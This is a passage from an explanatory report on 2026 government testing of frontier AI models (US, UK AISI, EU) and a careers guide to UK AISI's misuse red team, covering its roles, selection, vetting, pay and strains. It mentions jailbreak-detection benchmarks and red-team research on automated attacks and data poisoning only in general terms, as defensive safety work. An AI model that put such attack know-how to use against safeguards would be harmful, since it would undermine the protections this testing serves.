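An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, a week before Fable's launch, had already called for a more regular process. Under the order, national security agencies build classified tests of how well models carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to its first trusted partners.

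The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because the same official sets and applies the standard, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the tests, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. This would take extra time and money, but the centres it names already have secure facilities and suitable staff.

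The White House finished the framework by its August deadline. It covers only hacking ability, and companies can decline to take part (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). When officials met the companies on 4 August, they had no plan to publish the details (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private*). Senate Democrats were complaining of "unpredictable" governance (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*), and a secret threshold does little to answer that complaint. The framework also mainly concerns what models can do, so it does not by itself guarantee anyone time to attack their safeguards.

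In September the White House added an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which contained four commitments but no dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. All of this remains voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The plan is no substitute for red teaming, because an auditor could check whether a company follows its own procedures without trying to break a safeguard.

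The September request affected UK AISI more directly. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official said that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with allies, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model, according to City AM's *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026).

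Anthropic had not given UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. It said access was initially for US organisations only, and it was working with the government to expand it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access but said the institute still had strong relationships with all the leading developers. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, though Koopman and Stan identify only Mythos 5.1.

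The US government and UK AISI can both test a model before launch. If the US government finishes two weeks before the release date, UK AISI can still use those two weeks. If the company launches as soon as the US government finishes, UK AISI gets the model at the same time as everyone else, or later if the first release is only for American organisations. Any fault it finds will then already be in a product people are using.

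On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had already reversed the request, so companies could again give UK AISI early access without going against the White House. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Reuters' account in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal did not oblige either company to share anything.

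### Voluntary access and legal powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that a fine can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that refuses the Commission therefore risks a large fine or the loss of its European customers, while refusing UK AISI carries little legal risk.

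Voluntary access can go deeper than access required by law. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers much more than access to the models themselves. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it can't easily make the company's engineers explain the design candidly or build a special version for the next day's test. Companies may also share more when they expect help rather than a fine.

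The Mythos 5.1 case shows the corresponding weakness. A company can withdraw its cooperation, and its home government can press it to do so even when relations with the testers are good. An institute that depends on goodwill may also hesitate to publish a damaging result. No public evidence shows that UK AISI has done this, but the public accounts don't mention the terms that would reassure outsiders, such as a right to publish.

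Both companies now support a larger role for government in principle. OpenAI wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI, and Anthropic wants laws that apply equally to all leading developers. A legal minimum could guarantee testers access to a model and its safeguards for a fixed number of days before launch, while leaving companies free to offer more. But some companies might then offer only the minimum, and testers would lose the close cooperation that helped them find less obvious faults in 2025.

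## Getting hired, and what the job offers and costs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took applications for its Misuse Red Team until 30 September 2026. On 23 November its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, listed no open technical roles. Candidates can still send the Red Team an expression of interest, and recruiters will contact them if a suitable post comes up. The September notice is the best guide to the likely requirements for the next post.

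### The two roles and the experience they call for

The AI Security Institute was hiring research scientists and research engineers. Research scientists choose the questions, design the experiments and are responsible for the conclusions. Research engineers build the systems that run those experiments at scale and are responsible for speed, reliability and reproducibility. Staff can combine the two roles or alternate between them.

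One of the advertised projects is a benchmark for systems that look for misuse across many conversations. A scientist on the project might decide what counts as a sign that someone is developing a jailbreak, and which monitoring systems to compare. An engineer might build the software that runs thousands of conversations through each monitor and gets the same results when a colleague repeats the run. The scientist would also need to pick realistic conversations, because the benchmark won't be useful without them, however good the software is.

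For either role, the institute looks first for hands-on research with large language models, peer-reviewed publications at leading machine learning conferences or journals, and clean, documented research code. It also wants people with a sense of mission who can pursue their own ideas but put the team's work ahead of solo projects. It lists experience in red teaming or AI security as optional, along with research on alignment or control, production-quality software, mentoring, and running complex technical products.

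That order may surprise applicants from computer security. The institute seems more willing to teach a machine learning researcher to attack safeguards than to teach an experienced attacker to do machine learning research. Still, it describes both lists as examples and does not expect one person to have everything on them.

The emphasis has changed since 2024. The AI Safety Institute's notice from that year gave more space to threat models, evaluation infrastructure, and predicting the weaknesses of future models. A later safeguards notice, posted after the institute was renamed the AI Security Institute, listed twelve areas of required experience, including choosing research problems, writing code efficiently, knowing how advanced models are built and trained, and learning through coaching. A publication record was not among the twelve. The 2026 notice mentions one, which may mean that the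 institute has raised its standards, or only that it now states a preference it already had.

### Turning the criteria into evidence

A CV that lists "adversarial robustness" as a skill gives a recruiter little to judge. The table has examples of work a candidate could show instead.

| What the institute looks for | What a candidate could show |
|---|---|
| Research with language models | A study of how well a defence holds up, including the cases where it failed |
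| Peer-reviewed publications | A paper at a leading conference, or a careful reproduction of someone else's result as a first step |
| Clean research code | A public evaluation written in PyTorch or Inspect that a stranger can run |
| Independence and teamwork | A project the candidate chose, with a clear account of who did what |
| Security or red teaming (optional) | A vulnerability report that helped a developer fix a fault |
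| Production software (optional) | A tool that other people use and the candidate maintains |

PyTorch is a widely used machine learning framework, and Inspect is the institute's own open-source software for running evaluations.

A candidate can do a robustness study without a famous model or a new attack. For example, they could take a published defence, apply it to a small open-weight model on their own computer, and check whether it works as well as its inventors reported. They would need to measure how often it blocks both harmful and harmless requests, since a defence that refuses everything is easy to build. They should also report the uncertainty. If a defence fails on 5 of 100 test requests, its true failure rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 11 percent, so another defence that fails on 8 may be no worse.

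Practice has to stay within what the developer has authorised. Someone who attacks a commercial chatbot without permission may break its terms of use and lose their account. Posting a working jailbreak online to impress employers could help criminals, and it would be poor preparation for a job that depends on companies trusting testers with unpatched faults. Candidates can use existing public test sets, publish overall results without the successful attacks, and report any flaw privately to the developer. They can also enter public attack competitions, such as those run by Gray Swan, an AI security company that the institute names as a possible collaborator.

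The developers' bounty programmes are authorised too, but their confidentiality agreements may stop a candidate from showing an employer their best finding. A public study of an open-weight model is therefore useful even to someone who has already earned bounties. A candidate can also write a sample vulnerability report about a harmless fault in their own software. A good report includes the exact configuration tested, how often the fault appeared, its probable cause, its severity and how the developer could check a fix.

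People with a security background but few machine learning publications might look beyond UK AISI. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has advertised posts for people who study how AI changes what attackers can do. In one notice it asked for a record of relevant output, which could be tools, publications, technical reports, or a history of disclosing vulnerabilities or entering hacking contests. In another, it accepted certifications or practical experience in place of academic qualifications. Both posts called for enough knowledge of AI to reason about its effect on security, with room to learn more on the job. They would suit a penetration tester better than UK AISI's core list does, though they are not on the government's misuse red team.

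### The six stages of selection

The AI Security Institute tells applicants to expect some or all of six stages: an initial assessment, a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioural interview and a final interview with senior leaders. According to the institute's general guidance for technical roles, applicants submit a CV and a short written statement, then take one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test. The order and content can vary between candidates.

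Candidates would probably benefit from preparing to discuss one project in depth in the research interview, including why the question mattered, what result would have changed their minds and what they would do differently now. For the technical assessment, practice at writing ordinary, readable code under time pressure is likely to help more than knowledge of unusual jailbreaks. Applicants will also meet non-technical staff, so they should be able to explain a finding to an official who has never trained a model.

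Applicants may use AI to help with the application, but every example must be true and come from their own experience. The institute may withdraw an application if the applicant presents AI-generated experiences as their own.

The notice doesn't give the number of posts, the acceptance rate or the length of the process. It also leaves out how the institute weighs publications against test results, and which pay levels correspond to the junior, senior, staff and principal researchers it was willing to hire. An applicant can reasonably ask about pay levels on the screening call, before spending a weekend on a coding test.

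### Clearance and nationality

Before starting, every successful candidate must pass a criminal record check and meet the baseline personnel security standard, the government's basic pre-employment check. The AI Security Institute also strongly prefers people eligible for a counter-terrorist check, a higher level of vetting. A few posts require more vetting than that, and the institute says so in their job notices.

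For technical roles, AISI can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. Residence is a bigger obstacle than nationality. The counter-terrorist check and the next level, security clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK. The highest level, developed vetting, usually requires ten.

The institute could offer a job to a Brazilian researcher who has never lived in Britain and sponsor her visa, but she would probably not yet qualify for the check it strongly prefers. A Brazilian who has just finished a three-year doctorate in Edinburgh would probably meet the residence condition. A British citizen who has spent the past decade in California could have the same difficulty as the first applicant. People in this position should ask about vetting early, because the institute does not absolutely require the check.

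### Pay and pension

The AI Security Institute offered salaries from £65,000 to £145,000 a year, compared with £65,000 to £135,000 in its 2024 notice. Each salary combines base pay with a technical allowance, which the institute describes as an ordinary part of the salary that staff can spend as they like. The institute also contributes 28.97 percent of base pay to the employee's pension. Figures in the last column of the table are calculated at that rate and rounded to the nearest £50.

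| Level | Total salary | Base pay | Technical allowance | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,550 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,850 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,600 |

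Someone on £105,000 gets £61,620 in base pay and a £43,380 allowance. The employer's pension contribution is based only on base pay, so it comes to about £17,850. It would be about £30,400 if the allowance counted too. Base pay is the same at Levels 6 and 7, so moving from £125,000 to £145,000 does not increase the contribution. The totals are before tax, although they appear in the notice as "take-home salary". Candidates should ask which pension scheme they would join, because in a defined benefit scheme the employer's contribution does not build up in a personal pot.

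Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with attracting top technical people even though the private sector pays more. They don't say how much more, and they don't compare the institute's salaries with those at nonprofit testers such as FAR.AI.

Candidates comparing offers need to consider pensions and shares as well as salaries. Suppose a company offered £150,000 and a pension contribution of 5 percent of the whole salary (both invented figures). Its salary would be £45,000 higher than the institute's £105,000, but including pension contributions would shrink the gap to about £34,650. Company shares could widen the gap again, though by how much is hard to predict when a company's value may change quickly.

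### What the work offers

The strongest attraction of working at the AI Security Institute is access to several companies' models before release. The institute also offers staff plenty of computing power and freedom from product deadlines. A red teamer at a developer may know that company's safeguards better, but is unlikely to see as much of its competitors'. The government job is probably better for someone who wants to learn which defences work in general.

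The work also has visible effects. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing unreleased models, and in 2025 OpenAI changed its product within weeks of a report. The notice also advertises direct lines to the prime minister's office. The institute's directors wrote publicly to the prime minister on 30 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), but this is weak evidence that a newly hired researcher would influence policy. For most of the team, a fixed vulnerability is the more realistic reward.

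Staff get at least 25 days of annual leave, 8 public holidays, 5 days for learning and 3 for volunteering. They can work partly from home, and some can use government offices in Birmingham, Bristol, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh or Salford instead of London. These terms apply to direct employees, so someone on secondment (on loan from another employer) would need to check which ones carry over.

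### Confidentiality, dependence and strain

The institute gives staff opportunities to publish, and its red teamers have written about automated attacks, data poisoning and ways to protect the services that let customers retrain a company's model. Most of these topics concern methods. A detailed account of how someone broke a particular product's safeguards is harder to publish while the fault remains, so a researcher could do excellent work for a year and have little to show the next employer. Candidates who need publications for an academic career should ask how much of the team's time goes to publishable research and who approves papers.

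Company goodwill affects researchers' daily work as well as the institute's policy. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, nobody at UK AISI could test it before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that this threatens the institute's whole operating model, which depends on early access to the most advanced models. A researcher would still have other companies' models to attack and their own research to do, but the institute cannot guarantee early access, the most attractive benefit in the job notice.

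On 22 September the Financial Times reported that several UK AISI employees had taken leave or sought professional counselling because of psychological difficulties. *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (이, 2026), a summary for South Korea's Electronic Times, attributes the account to four people familiar with the matter. They pointed to intense testing before each new release and to how fast the technology was improving and spreading.

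"Several" people in an organisation of roughly 100 or more is enough to take seriously, but it isn't a rate, and the summary doesn't single out the red team. The pressure described fits the red team's work, though, because companies set launch dates and a late model can squeeze weeks of testing into days. An applicant could ask how many launches the team covered in the past year, whether people rest between them and what support they get after working with disturbing material.

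A safety researcher at a developer may have to criticise the company that pays them, a risk that outside testers avoid. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who warned that the dismissals could discourage colleagues from raising concerns or working with independent experts, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). This account comes from people who had just lost their jobs, and it does not establish why OpenAI dismissed them. The Civil Service Code governs the conduct of government researchers, who cannot campaign in public as freely as someone at a nonprofit.

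### The American centre in 2026

In April the government hired a director for CAISSI, the US testing centre, and fired that person within days. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. According to ABC News, the centre still had no permanent leader by November, and the head of its parent institute was also serving as acting director.

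The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. This may matter more to a researcher than the changes in leadership, because published work lets outsiders check a tester's methods and gives the tester something to show when applying for another job.

Control of the centre has been shifting towards the White House. On 12 October Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department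 and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think that closeness to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, in which case a tester's report might reach powerful people sooner but be less likely to reach the public. Cairncross's office reportedly made the September request for first access, so an American tester might get a model before the British do for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the testing.

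Anyone considering a job at CAISSI should ask who would supervise them and who can change or withhold a report. They should also ask whether the job involves attacking American companies' safeguards at all, because the centre concentrates on capabilities.

### Moving between employers

The AI Security Institute's technical staff includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although the institute doesn't say how many of them work on misuse. People can also move into government on secondment, which may suit someone who wants to try the work without permanently leaving their employer.

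Where people go after leaving the institute is less well documented. AISI lists Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director, but doesn't say what they did next. Some senior staff stay in government. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also become security adviser to the AI Taskforce. The planned transfers from CAISSI to the White House are another example. All of these people held senior posts, so their careers are a poor guide to where a junior red teamer might go after two or three years.

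The skills should transfer well, since developers and nonprofits also need people who can find and explain weaknesses in safeguards. Confidential knowledge is more awkward, because a government tester who joins a developer may know about unpatched faults in its competitors' products. Before accepting a government offer, candidates should ask what they would have to keep secret after leaving. They should also ask how the civil service's business appointment rules would apply to them, since these can restrict the jobs that former officials take.
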